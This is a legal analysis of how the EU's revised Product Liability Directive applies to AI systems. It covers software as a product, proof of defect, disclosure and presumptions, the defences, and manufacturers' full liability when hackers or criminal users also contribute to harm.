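# How the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI and the acts of third parties

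## What the directive covers and who can be liable

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm that defective products cause. Lawyers usually call it the revised Product Liability Directive, because it replaces a 1985 law on the same subject. Its biggest change is that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Under Article 13(1), it still owes the victim full compensation when a defect and someone else's act, such as a hacker's, together cause the harm. The 1985 law had the same rule, but it matters more when the product is an AI model that a criminal can misuse. The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026.

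### Strict liability and the law of 1985

Suppose the handle of a kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the owner. Under fault-based liability, the owner has to prove that the manufacturer did something careless or intentionally wrong, such as skipping a stress test that any competent firm would have run. Under strict liability, the owner has to prove instead that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. The manufacturer is then liable even if its quality control was spotless. A severe burn is not enough without a defect, which means that the kettle lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

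Europe has had strict liability for products since Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive). A directive requires each member state to pass national law that achieves its result by a deadline, a step known as transposition. Victims then sue under that national law. Austria transposed the 1985 directive in 1988 and Germany in 1989.

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. Software inside a car's brake controller was covered because the car was the product. For decades, it was unclear whether downloaded software or software running on a remote server counted as "movable". The old law also focused on the moment when a product left its manufacturer, which suits goods that stay the same after sale better than software that its developer keeps changing. EU legislators cited uncertainty about the meaning of "product" as one reason for replacing the directive.

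The 2024 directive is also a "full harmonisation" measure. Under Article 3, member states may not give victims less or more protection than the directive does, unless the directive itself allows it. For instance, a national parliament cannot cap compensation or change the ten-year period after a product's release within which most victims must sue. Member states still have some leeway. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 states from about August, describes a Danish plan to keep older national rules on the liability of distributors. Denmark argues that those rules are based on fault and that the directive does not affect fault-based claims. If a Danish distributor contests this, the courts will have to decide whether Denmark is right.

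### Software, and the exclusion of information

Article 4(1) adds software to the list of products. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service, so a chatbot in a browser is as much a product as the firmware in a thermostat. (A recital is one of the numbered explanations before a law's articles; it guides interpretation but creates no rule of its own.) The recital lists AI systems as an example of software, and their providers count as manufacturers. The directive does not define "software". The German government sees this as an advantage in its bill to transpose the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), because it leaves the law open to future technology.

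Information is also not a product under Recital 13, an exclusion that could matter a great deal for chatbots. The idea comes from the KRONE case (C-65/20), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and the 1985 directive did not cover services.

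Wagner (2026), a law professor in Berlin, argues in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert statement to the German parliament, that the exclusion of bad advice also covers chatbots. On this view, if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and the user falls ill, the user has no product liability claim. Wagner concedes that the Court's main reason for the exclusion has weakened, because the 2024 directive covers some digital services. But recital 13 repeats the exclusion, and Wagner thinks it is right because a court that asks only whether a product is defective has no good way to weigh freedom of information against a person's reputation or privacy.

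There are several arguments against this. The recital's own examples of information are media files, e-books and bare source code, all fixed content that somebody wrote and software merely carries. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the program runs, and recital 13 describes software as capable of "causing damage through its execution". Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recital 17 even counts the live traffic data in a navigation system, which is clearly information, as a component of the product. On this reading, a wrong drug dose results from a defect in the software, which produces doses without any safeguard. Wagner's concern about free speech also has less force for drug doses than for defamation, which the directive does not cover.

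Still, the horseradish column also came out of a faulty process, but that did not help the reader. If every wrong answer counts as proof of a fault in the software behind it, the exclusion will hardly ever apply to AI. The Court of Justice will have to decide when a wrong answer amounts to a software defect, and until it does, a claimant with a chatbot case runs a real risk of losing at the threshold.

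Some claims avoid the problem. If an AI agent wipes the family photos from a laptop, running the software caused the damage, and it doesn't matter whether the agent said anything false. Claims about design may also fare better than claims about content. In April 2026, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, urged the Bundestag, the German parliament, to make clear that "software" covers every kind of digital product. She pointed to addiction, depression and suicidality that the design of online games or social media may cause. Whether victims can sue over such harm depends on whether the law classes the game or platform as a product or a service. A chatbot that fosters dependence raises the same question.

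### Openly released models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). A university group that posts a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to use, change and pass on should be exempt. The exemption does not cover a company that charges for its model, or a developer who supplies one in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

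It is unclear whether the open-source exemption covers a company that gives its model weights away but earns money from hosting or from customers whom the free model attracts. Charging nothing does not settle the question, because the directive's definition of market supply includes free supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Recital 14 is little help, because it says that posting software in an open repository counts as supply only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, which is the point in dispute. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software businesses, would not rely on the exemption for a free tool on a company's website, but is unsure. The licence also matters, because Recital 14 describes software that anyone may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve, and some models that their developers call open have licences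 that forbid certain uses.

When the exemption applies, it protects only the model's developer. A company that builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for damage caused by the model's defects (recital 15). But if a person downloads the exempt model and uses it directly to harm someone, there is no such company, so the victim has no manufacturer to claim against under the directive.

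### Who is liable along the supply chain

Suppose an American developer trains an AI model, a Munich firm builds it into a home heating controller, and a defect in the model makes a boiler overheat and start a fire.

The Munich firm is liable as manufacturer of the product and cannot avoid liability by blaming the model (Article 8(1)). The developer is also liable, as manufacturer of a defective component, but only if the Munich firm integrated the model or agreed to its integration, and the model made the controller defective. A component can be intangible and need only be "inter-connected" with the product, so it should not matter whether the controller holds a copy of the model or calls it over the internet. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the controller's design or the Munich firm's instructions. If both are liable, the victim can claim full compensation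 from either.

A company that puts its own name on somebody else's system also counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that develops a system for its own use, because the first use in the course of business counts as "putting into service", which has the same effect as a sale. Merely using AI does not make anyone a manufacturer. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT is liable for mistakes in them under the ordinary rules for tax advisers.

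If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer, which is whoever first places the product on the EU market, and the manufacturer's authorised representative, an agent in the EU with a written mandate for certain tasks. If neither exists, liability falls on the business that stores and ships the product. These rules work well for a controller shipped as a physical product. When Europeans use a model directly on an American company's website, there may be no business in between, and the victim has to pursue the American company itself. Even where there is a representative, it may be unable to pay damages. Wagner warned the Bundestag that many representatives act for a large number of foreign manufacturers and have doubtful finances, and suggested compulsory insurance. Distributors are liable only if they fail for a month to name either their own supplier or a business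 in the EU further up the supply chain. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that lead consumers to think the marketplace is the seller.

Article 8(2) treats anyone as the manufacturer of an AI system if they make a "substantial modification" to it after its release, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then put the result on the market or into service. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. Retraining a general chat model to recommend drug doses would probably meet both conditions, but retraining it to write more politely would not.

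The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is harder to apply. Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer keeps control when it authorises or consents to a modification, so a developer that sells customers a retraining service may remain liable for the retrained model. The directive does not make clear whether an open licence that lets anybody modify a model amounts to consent, and Wendehorst told the Bundestag that the definition of control is among the directive's weak points. The business that did the retraining can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part that its change did not affect. That defence suits a refurbished washing machine, but retraining often changes parameters throughout a neural network, so it will be hard to identify an unaffected part.

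### Which harms, and whose

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used partly for work is covered unless it is the defective product itself, but property used only for work is excluded. Recital 22 also excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and also pain and suffering if national law allows it. Claims over data will mostly be small. In the Bundestag papers, Wagner gives the example of the price of buying an e-book again, and a victim who has a free backup may have lost nothing.

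Any natural person can claim, even one who neither bought nor used the product. A neighbour whose car burns in the boiler fire has the same rights as the boiler's owner. Heirs can take over a claim, and so can an insurer that has already paid the victim. Companies cannot claim for their own harm.

The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy, or financial loss that does not follow from one of the covered harms. These are large gaps for AI. An AI system that rejects a job applicant because of her sex, or leaks her medical file, has not caused an injury that the directive recognises. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Victims of harms the directive does not cover must rely on contract law, data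 protection law or fault-based liability. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission has withdrawn it.

Few people support the directive's exclusion of damage to business property. Wagner points out that if a defective product causes a crash between a private car and a delivery van, the car's owner can claim under the directive but the van's owner cannot, which he calls absurd. He doubts that a member state may fix this on its own, because the Court of Justice once struck down a French law that went beyond the 1985 directive. Wendehorst told the Bundestag that a state may do so, because full harmonisation binds states only within the field the directive covers, and damage to business property lies outside it. Her argument is stronger, since the judgment she relies on, *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), dealt with property in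 professional use. Even Wagner would leave out business data for now. If malware took over a vulnerable product and destroyed a company's data, the product's manufacturer could face enormous claims.

### When the new law starts, and where it is late

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The EU's first published text had 9 December instead, and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives that date. Reed Smith reports that a corrigendum, an official correction, changed it to 8 December. The 1985 directive continues to govern products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither law.

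An AI system released in October 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, whose application to software is uncertain. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and recital 40 extends this to changes made through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. A substantial enough update in 2027 should therefore bring the older system under the new law.

Many states will miss the 9 December deadline. By Reed Smith's count in the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress. Germany has since finished too. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky found that the Austrian justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October.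 Consultation ended on 12 November, and there was still no government bill on 4 December.

Suppose a defective AI system injures a woman in Vienna in January 2027 and Austria has still not transposed the directive. She cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, because the Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive alone puts no duties on private parties. She could invoke it only against the state or a body close to it, such as a public hospital that had built the system. Against a company she must use Austria's Product Liability Act of 1988. Austrian courts have to read that Act in line with the new directive as far as its words allow, but the Act defines a product as a movable *physical* thing, and that definition may not stretch to an AI system in the cloud. She could still try to prove that the company was at fault. Failing that, she could sue Austria. Under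 the Court's *Francovich* ruling of 1991, a state that transposes a directive late can owe compensation for the resulting losses, and a later ruling established that taking no steps to transpose it by the deadline is a serious enough breach. She would have to show that she would have won her case if Austria had passed the law on time.

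## How a claimant proves that an AI system was defective

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an AI app that reads the glucose sensor on her arm and sets the dose on her insulin pump. One night the sensor sends one false high reading. The app orders far too much insulin, and she faints, falls and breaks her hip. To win compensation from the app's developer, she has to prove under Article 10(1) of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive that she suffered damage, that the app was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

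The broken hip is easy to prove. Because the app ran the pump by itself, the developer can hardly argue that it supplied only information, which is not a product. The defect and the causal link are harder to prove, because most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. National law sets the standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability.

### Why "strict" liability still turns on defect

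The woman does not have to show that the developer was careless, but the overdose alone does not prove a defect. The test under Article 7(1) is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not the safety she personally expected.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, argues that this makes the directive a hybrid of strict and fault-based liability. If one bottle leaves the factory with a crack, a court only has to compare it with the manufacturer's own specification, and the manufacturer's care is irrelevant. A design flaw affects every unit, so the court has to decide how safe the design should have been. Wagner thinks this requires weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, which is much like deciding whether somebody was negligent. Germany's highest civil court weighs costs and benefits, but France's has refused to do so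 for medicines. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by the European Law Institute, an independent legal research body, whose main authors include Wendehorst, expects the dispute to last until the Court of Justice settles it.

Most AI claims will be about design, because every copy of a model is normally identical. That makes the first case harder but may help later victims. Under Recital 30, a court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Once one user has won a case over a particular version of the dosing app, the next user's case should be much shorter.

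The European Law Institute also points out that a claimant can rely on what the software did and does not have to find the faulty code or show what correct code would look like. But some software errors are unavoidable, so she must show that the public is entitled to expect an app like this not to make the error it made.

### What the court considers

Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine, one of which is the product's design and instructions. The woman will argue that the app had no limit on a single dose and did not wait for a second reading. The developer may reply that its instructions told users to check high readings by hand. This reply will not help it much, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

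The court must also consider how other products can foreseeably affect the app. Glucose sensors sometimes misread, and the app cannot work without one, so a design that accepts every reading as correct seems inadequate even if the sensor's manufacturer is also to blame.

Safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, also count in deciding whether a product is defective. The European Law Institute thinks the new reference to legally required safety may help victims where the law sets specific rules for software. Wagner thinks it changes nothing, and gives the example of a diesel car that breaks emission limits, which does not make the car defective when it crashes. He is right about the car, but the directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Wagner relies on recital 34, which rules out such a presumption only for recalls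 and similar interventions. He is more convincing when he argues that a product can meet every safety rule and still be defective. The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, mostly sets general and procedural requirements, so complying with it is weak evidence that a particular dose was safe.

Courts normally judge a product by the standards of the day it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterwards, Article 7(2)(e) moves the date to when that control ends. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control. The developer could still update the app on the night of the accident, so a court should apply the standards of that night. A newer, safer version does not by itself make the old one defective.

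### Continued learning and unexpected behaviour

Another factor is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Recital 32 states that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour, but it is only a recital, and the articles still require a defect. Without that requirement, developers would be liable for almost any harm their models cause, since machine learning often produces behaviour that nobody planned. The recital also refers to the public's expectation that developers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. The better reading is therefore that developers are liable for unexpected behaviour only if the product was less safe than people may expect. If the app was less safe than that, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that it never foresaw the overdose.

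Suppose instead that the app adapts to each user and, over several months, wrongly learned that this woman needs more insulin. The European Law Institute argues that a hazardous ability to learn can itself be the defect. The app had that ability on the day of release, so the developer cannot blame what the app learned later.

Under the directive, this factor applies to any type of product that can keep learning or acquire new features. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, would apply it only to generative AI, on the ground that other AI does not change after release. That distinction is mistaken, because many generative models have fixed parameters once released, while a system that only predicts insulin needs may keep adjusting itself. Izquierdo Grau is more persuasive in arguing that the ten-year limit on claims fits badly with a product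 that keeps changing. The period restarts only if the learning amounts to a substantial modification.

### Safe compared with what?

The directive does not state how well an AI system has to perform. Scholars have proposed several benchmarks, and the same claimant could win under one and lose under another.

A careful nurse would have retested after one odd reading, so the app does badly if the court compares its decision with a human's. One version of this benchmark looks at risk instead of single decisions. According to Izquierdo Grau, the Spanish scholar Atienza Navarro asks whether a product's ability to learn substantially reduces the risk compared with a human doing the same task. The human comparison is natural for an app that replaces human decisions, but AI makes different mistakes from people. The app might prevent hundreds of overdoses that tired patients would have given themselves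 and still cause one that no nurse would have caused.

Other Spanish scholars, Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro, ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the harm by adopting a reasonable alternative. A comparable AI system is useful evidence of this. If rival apps wait for a second reading, the woman has a strong case. The test is harder to apply when the error lies deep in a neural network, because retraining to fix one mistake may cause others. Under the directive, the existence of a better app is also not enough to make the others defective.

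Wagner and the American law professor Mark Geistfeld have argued for judging autonomous systems by their average performance rather than by a single failure. If the app causes far fewer overdoses than patients do, it may not be defective, and the woman may get nothing. This approach makes sense for a design that all users share, and it avoids penalising a system that makes people safer overall. But the developer holds most of the accident data, and could escape liability for a crude flaw because the system performs well on average. People may also be entitled to expect that some things never happen. The European Law Institute leaves national courts to decide whether a chatbot encouraging someone to commit suicide is one of them.

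Courts must consider all the circumstances, so they need not choose a single benchmark. A poor overall record should count heavily against the developer, but a good record should not excuse a failure that a cheap safeguard, such as a dose limit, would have prevented.

### Getting the evidence

Article 9 helps a claimant who cannot see inside the system. She must first present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. A hospital report and the pump's record of the dose should be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the app's logs, test results and reports of similar overdoses.

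The developer may have to compile new documents from the information it holds. The court can require it to present them in an understandable form, which matters because a judge can do little with a file of model parameters. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who attends a hearing. The developer can also ask for evidence from the woman, such as the settings on her phone.

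The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies that are not parties to the lawsuit. If the app runs on another firm's model and that firm holds the logs, the woman may need to sue both companies.

### What the court may presume

If the evidence still falls short, the woman can use rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the court assumes until the defendant disproves them. Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

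- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence. It can still rebut the presumption by proving in some other way that the app was safe.
- The woman shows that the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the harm she suffered. This includes a missing logging function if the law requires one, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems once those duties apply. The developer could try to show that the app was safe despite the breach.
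- The woman shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. A pump that empties its whole reservoir at once would probably qualify, but a dose that would have suited a true reading might not. The developer could rebut this by showing, for example, that somebody had damaged the pump.

Article 10(3) contains a separate presumption that the defect caused the damage. It applies once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Too much insulin typically causes fainting, so the woman would not have to prove each step from the dose to the fall. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that she tripped before the insulin took effect.

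Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure and shows that what she is trying to prove is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties. The claimant has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI works. The developer can dispute the difficulties and rebut the presumption. This provision will probably matter most for AI, though national courts could interpret "excessive" and "likely" differently.

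### The same case with and without the logs

Suppose the developer hands over logs showing that the app ordered the dose within seconds of receiving one high reading. Complaint files show two similar overdoses, and an expert testifies that a second reading would have prevented all three. The court could find a defect on that evidence alone. If the expert cannot tell why the model chose such a large dose, the woman can argue that a defect is at least likely and ask the court to presume it. Under the presumption about typical damage, the court then presumes that the defect caused her fall, and the developer has to disprove what the court has presumed.

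If the developer withholds the logs, the court presumes a defect, and the woman no longer needs an expert to explain the design. But the presumption does not cover causation, and the directive has a gap on that point. The rule on typical damage requires an "established" defect, and a court that has only presumed a defect may not know what it is. The rule for excessive difficulties applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", so a developer could argue that it does not apply without disclosure. A court is unlikely to let the developer benefit from its own refusal, and in this case the pump's record helps to prove causation anyway.

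If the developer never kept logs, it has none to disclose. The woman would then have to show that the law required logging, or rely on the rule for claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case. The directive does not settle what happens if the developer deleted the logs after the accident.

National law still decides some questions about causation. The European Law Institute gives the example of software and hardware that both have proven flaws, when nobody can tell which one caused the harm. National law would also decide causation if the app had only recommended the dose and the woman had injected it herself. The answer may therefore depend on which country she sues in.

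### The defence that the defect arose after release

A manufacturer is not liable under Article 11(1)(c) if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This rule is sensible for products that wear out, such as kettles. The app's developer might try to use it by showing that the launch version was safe and that a later update introduced the error.

Article 11(2) rules out that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. An AI system is software, and its developer can usually update it, so the developer can rarely use the defence. It still could if another firm had retrained the model without its consent, or if the woman had failed to install a safety update. It is less clear whether a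 company that posts model weights for download keeps control merely because it could post a corrected version.

Wagner thinks that liability for missing updates amounts to a duty to supply them, and is puzzled that recital 51 denies that duty. The directive does not let a customer demand an update, but a developer that leaves a dangerous flaw unpatched may have to pay for the resulting harm.

### The defence that science could not have found the defect

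The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) protects a manufacturer if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control, which suggests that a developer can lose the defence after launch. If researchers publish a way to find the flaw while the developer can still update the app, the developer should no longer be able to rely on what was known at launch.

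The defence is hardest to apply when developers know that a type of failure can occur but cannot predict each instance. They know, for example, that models sometimes respond badly to unusual inputs, but they cannot list every input that will cause this. Whether a defect was discoverable may then depend on how it is described. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that a system "orders a triple dose after this exact sequence of readings", but anyone could have discovered that it "acts on an implausible reading without checking it".

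The broader description is better, because a developer can guard against a known type of failure without predicting each instance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1995, in a case about a reusable mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The danger of such cracks was well known, so it did not matter that the manufacturer could not have found the crack in this bottle. The defence should therefore fail for familiar AI errors and succeed only for a type of failure that was new to science. Even if the defence fails, the woman wins only if she has proved a defect, and the developer may argue that nobody is entitled to expect an app that never errs.

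In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau argued before the directive's adoption that legislators should abolish the defence for AI or that courts should read it very narrowly. He feared that manufacturers could otherwise use the unpredictability of AI to avoid liability. The legislators kept the defence, but Article 18 lets member states exclude it. Member states may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. For example, a state could exclude the defence for medical AI if it can justify doing so.

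## When a third party also causes the harm

Under Article 13(1) of the revised Product Liability Directive, a developer can't reduce its liability for harm caused by a defective product because a third party also helped to cause that harm. Suppose a hacker used an unprotected connection between the sensor and the insulin app to send the false reading that made the app order an overdose. If the app was defective and the defect helped to cause the woman's broken hip, the developer still owes her full compensation, although it may try to recover money from the hacker.

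### The rule of 1985 and what changed

The rule comes from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (1985). Under its Article 8(1), a third party's act or omission did not reduce the producer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. In 2024, the European Union kept the rule but extended it from the "producer" to every "economic operator" that the revised directive can make liable. It also changed the wording so that liability may not be "reduced or disallowed" because of a third party's act, where the old text had only "reduced".

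The extra words close a small gap in the old Article 8, which let courts reduce or disallow liability when the victim was at fault but mentioned only reduction in its paragraph on third parties. A manufacturer could have argued that a third party's act, though it could not reduce liability, might remove it entirely. The argument was weak, because a recital of the 1985 directive stated that other people's acts leave the producer's liability unaffected. French law has a similar exception, however. *Rupture de l'élastique de la nacelle d'un manège forain* (Kahn, 2026), a commentary on a recent French case, explains that a third party's act releases the manufacturer only if it amounts to force majeure, an event that the manufacturer could neither foresee nor resist. Kahn finds such a case hard to imagine, because a product that does harm in a wholly unforeseeable way will not be defective. The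 new wording leaves even less room for the exception.

French courts have applied the old rule strictly. In December 2014, an Airbus A320 operated by Indonesia AirAsia crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. Investigators found cracked solder joints in an electronic module that limits the rudder's movement. The module had malfunctioned 23 times that year, and the maintenance staff had not replaced it, although the procedure required them to. On the last flight it failed four times. The crew handled the first three warnings correctly, but their response to the fourth disconnected the autopilot, and the plane stalled.

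Relatives of the dead sought interim payments from Airbus and from Artus, which made the module. An appeal court refused, partly because mistakes in maintenance and in the cockpit made the manufacturers' liability seriously disputable. The Cour de cassation (2018), France's highest civil court, overturned that decision because the appeal court had found a defect in the module and so could not rely on what third parties had done. The ruling concerned only interim payments, and the third parties were careless rather than criminal. But the French version of Article 8(1) does not distinguish between careless and criminal acts, and neither does the German version, *§ 6 ProdHaftG*, which refers only to the act of a third party.

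### Defect and causation come first

A court applies Article 13(1) only after finding that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the damage. If a third party's act also helped cause the damage, the court may not lower the award for that reason. The rule creates no liability for a safe product, so the manufacturer of a well-made crowbar isn't liable if a burglar breaks someone's arm with it.

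A German case shows how a claim can fail before the rule matters. A man was injured when a water heater he had installed himself exploded. An appeal court held that the theoretical possibility of an explosion at a low water level was a defect. In *Produkthaftung* (2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed. People may expect a product to be safe in ordinary use and foreseeable misuse, but a manufacturer need not guard against every careless way of handling it. The appeal court had also not established that a low water level, rather than a faulty connection, caused this explosion. The Federal Court sent the case back for new findings. The outcome should be the same if a plumber had installed the heater, because a third party's mistake does not remove the need to prove a defect.

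A third party's behaviour can also affect whether the product counts as defective. In the case that Kahn discusses, which the Cour de cassation decided in February 2026, an elastic cord snapped on a funfair ride that shoots passengers into the air, and a passenger broke a leg. An expert report listed several possible causes, including heat where the operator had stored the cord. The court still found the cord defective, and noted that the operator had not used it in an abnormal and unforeseeable way. Kahn infers that if the operator had, the cord might not have counted as defective. So a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because of what a third party did, but it can use the same conduct to argue that its product was not defective. Developers of AI models are likely to make that argument when a user commits a crime.

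### Outsiders, other businesses and the victim

Recital 55 describes the third party as someone other than a potentially liable economic operator. A hacker fits that description, as does a clinic that only uses a defective AI system.

If the other contributor is a business also liable under the directive, Article 12 makes the two jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from either. This applies to the Munich firm and the American developer in the boiler fire. Whichever pays can then seek a share from the other under national law (Article 14), a right known as recourse. The directive makes an exception for small software companies. If the developer was a micro or small enterprise when it released the model, the Munich firm can waive recourse against it in their contract.

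Article 15 rules out any contract term that limits liability towards the injured person. Terms of use that forbid crime therefore do not protect a developer when a user hurts somebody, although a court may consider them in deciding whether the model was defective.

Under Article 13(2), however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. Recital 55 gives the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If the woman with diabetes ignored a security update for months, she could lose part of her compensation even though a hacker carried out the attack. It is not always obvious whose fault counts against the victim. Under § 6 ProdHaftG, if a friend borrows a car and carelessly contributes to damage to it, the friend's fault counts against the owner's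 claim for the car.

### Who bears the loss when the criminal cannot pay

Suppose a defective AI model and a criminal together cause a bystander €100,000 of injury, and a court puts 80% of the blame on the criminal. The developer owes the bystander the full €100,000. It may then seek €80,000 from the criminal, but it will recover nothing if the criminal has no money or the police never find him.

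Under a rule of proportionate shares, the developer would owe only €20,000, and the bystander would have to claim the rest from the criminal. If the bystander was 30% at fault, the court could cut the award to €70,000 under Article 13(2). The table assumes that national law would still divide that sum 80:20 between the criminal and the developer.

| Situation | Developer owes the bystander | Developer may seek from the criminal | Bystander receives if the criminal cannot pay |
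|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1), bystander not at fault | €100,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 |
| Proportionate shares | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Article 13(2), bystander 30% at fault | €70,000 | €56,000 | €70,000 |
| Model not defective | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The usual argument for making the manufacturer bear this risk is that it can buy insurance and spread the cost over all its customers, while one injury can ruin a victim. Wagner traces this argument to Roger Traynor, a California judge from the 1940s to the 1960s, whose opinions influenced the European Commission official in charge of the 1985 directive. The argument is a good reason to protect bystanders, who neither chose the model nor profit from it.

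The objection is that a company with a fifth of the blame may have to pay for all the harm. An AI developer could face this many times over, because every criminal who finds a flaw in a widely used model can exploit it. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million ECU (the euro's forerunner). Germany had such a cap. The 2024 directive allows no such cap, so the only limits are the number of victims and what the developer can pay.

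A party that has compensated the victim can also seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the funfair case, the ride's operator had to compensate the passenger in full, and an appeal court let it recover only half from the cord's manufacturer. The Cour de cassation held that an operator who was not at fault in using the product can recover the full amount. Kahn describes this as a departure from the earlier practice of splitting the compensation equally between parties who are liable without fault. By the same reasoning, a French clinic that had compensated a patient for a defective AI system's mistake could recover the full amount from the developer, as long as the clinic had used the system properly.

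### When the user is the criminal

Recital 55 gives the example of a third party "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product". This is usually a crime, so a third party's crime does not by itself end the manufacturer's liability.

The outcome is less clear when a user asks a model for help in hurting a stranger and the model provides it. Nobody has hacked anything, and the model has done what its user wanted. The stranger can win a claim only if the lack of adequate safeguards made the model defective.

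There is a good case that an AI model can be defective because it helps a user commit violence. The test is the safety that the public at large may expect, and the public includes people who never use the product. In the water heater case, the Federal Court of Justice referred to dangers to both users and uninvolved third parties. It also held that manufacturers must do more to prevent greater dangers, and more to protect life and health than property. Developers know that some users will seek help with violence. Many train their models to refuse and say so publicly, which gives people a reason to expect refusal. Under the cost-benefit test that Wagner favours, a developer that leaves out a cheap safeguard against a known kind of misuse has a weak defence.

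Safety law may also require safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of what the models can do, whatever their intended use. If a developer ignored such a duty, the stranger could ask the court to presume a defect. The developer would reply that these duties are meant to prevent large-scale harm, not a single assault.

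Kierans and colleagues also argue that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. They draw a comparison with nuclear operators, who are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. This is an argument about what the law should be, and the comparison fits the theft of a model better than a customer's misuse of it.

Recital 46 gives the developer its strongest textual support. It limits reasonably foreseeable use to the intended use, the ordinary use, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An assault is not lawful, even if it is predictable. The developer can also argue that its model worked as designed and, like a kitchen knife, is not defective merely because someone used it to hurt a person.

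However, recital 46 explains the presumptions of defect, and its definition of foreseeable use applies only to the presumption for obvious malfunctions. Recital 31 deals with the test of defect itself and does not mention lawfulness. It extends foreseeable use to "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". That does not help the stranger much, because the recital's examples are a distracted machine operator and a child, and hardly anyone would call an assault reasonable. Article 7(2) is more helpful because it requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so foreseeable use is only one factor.

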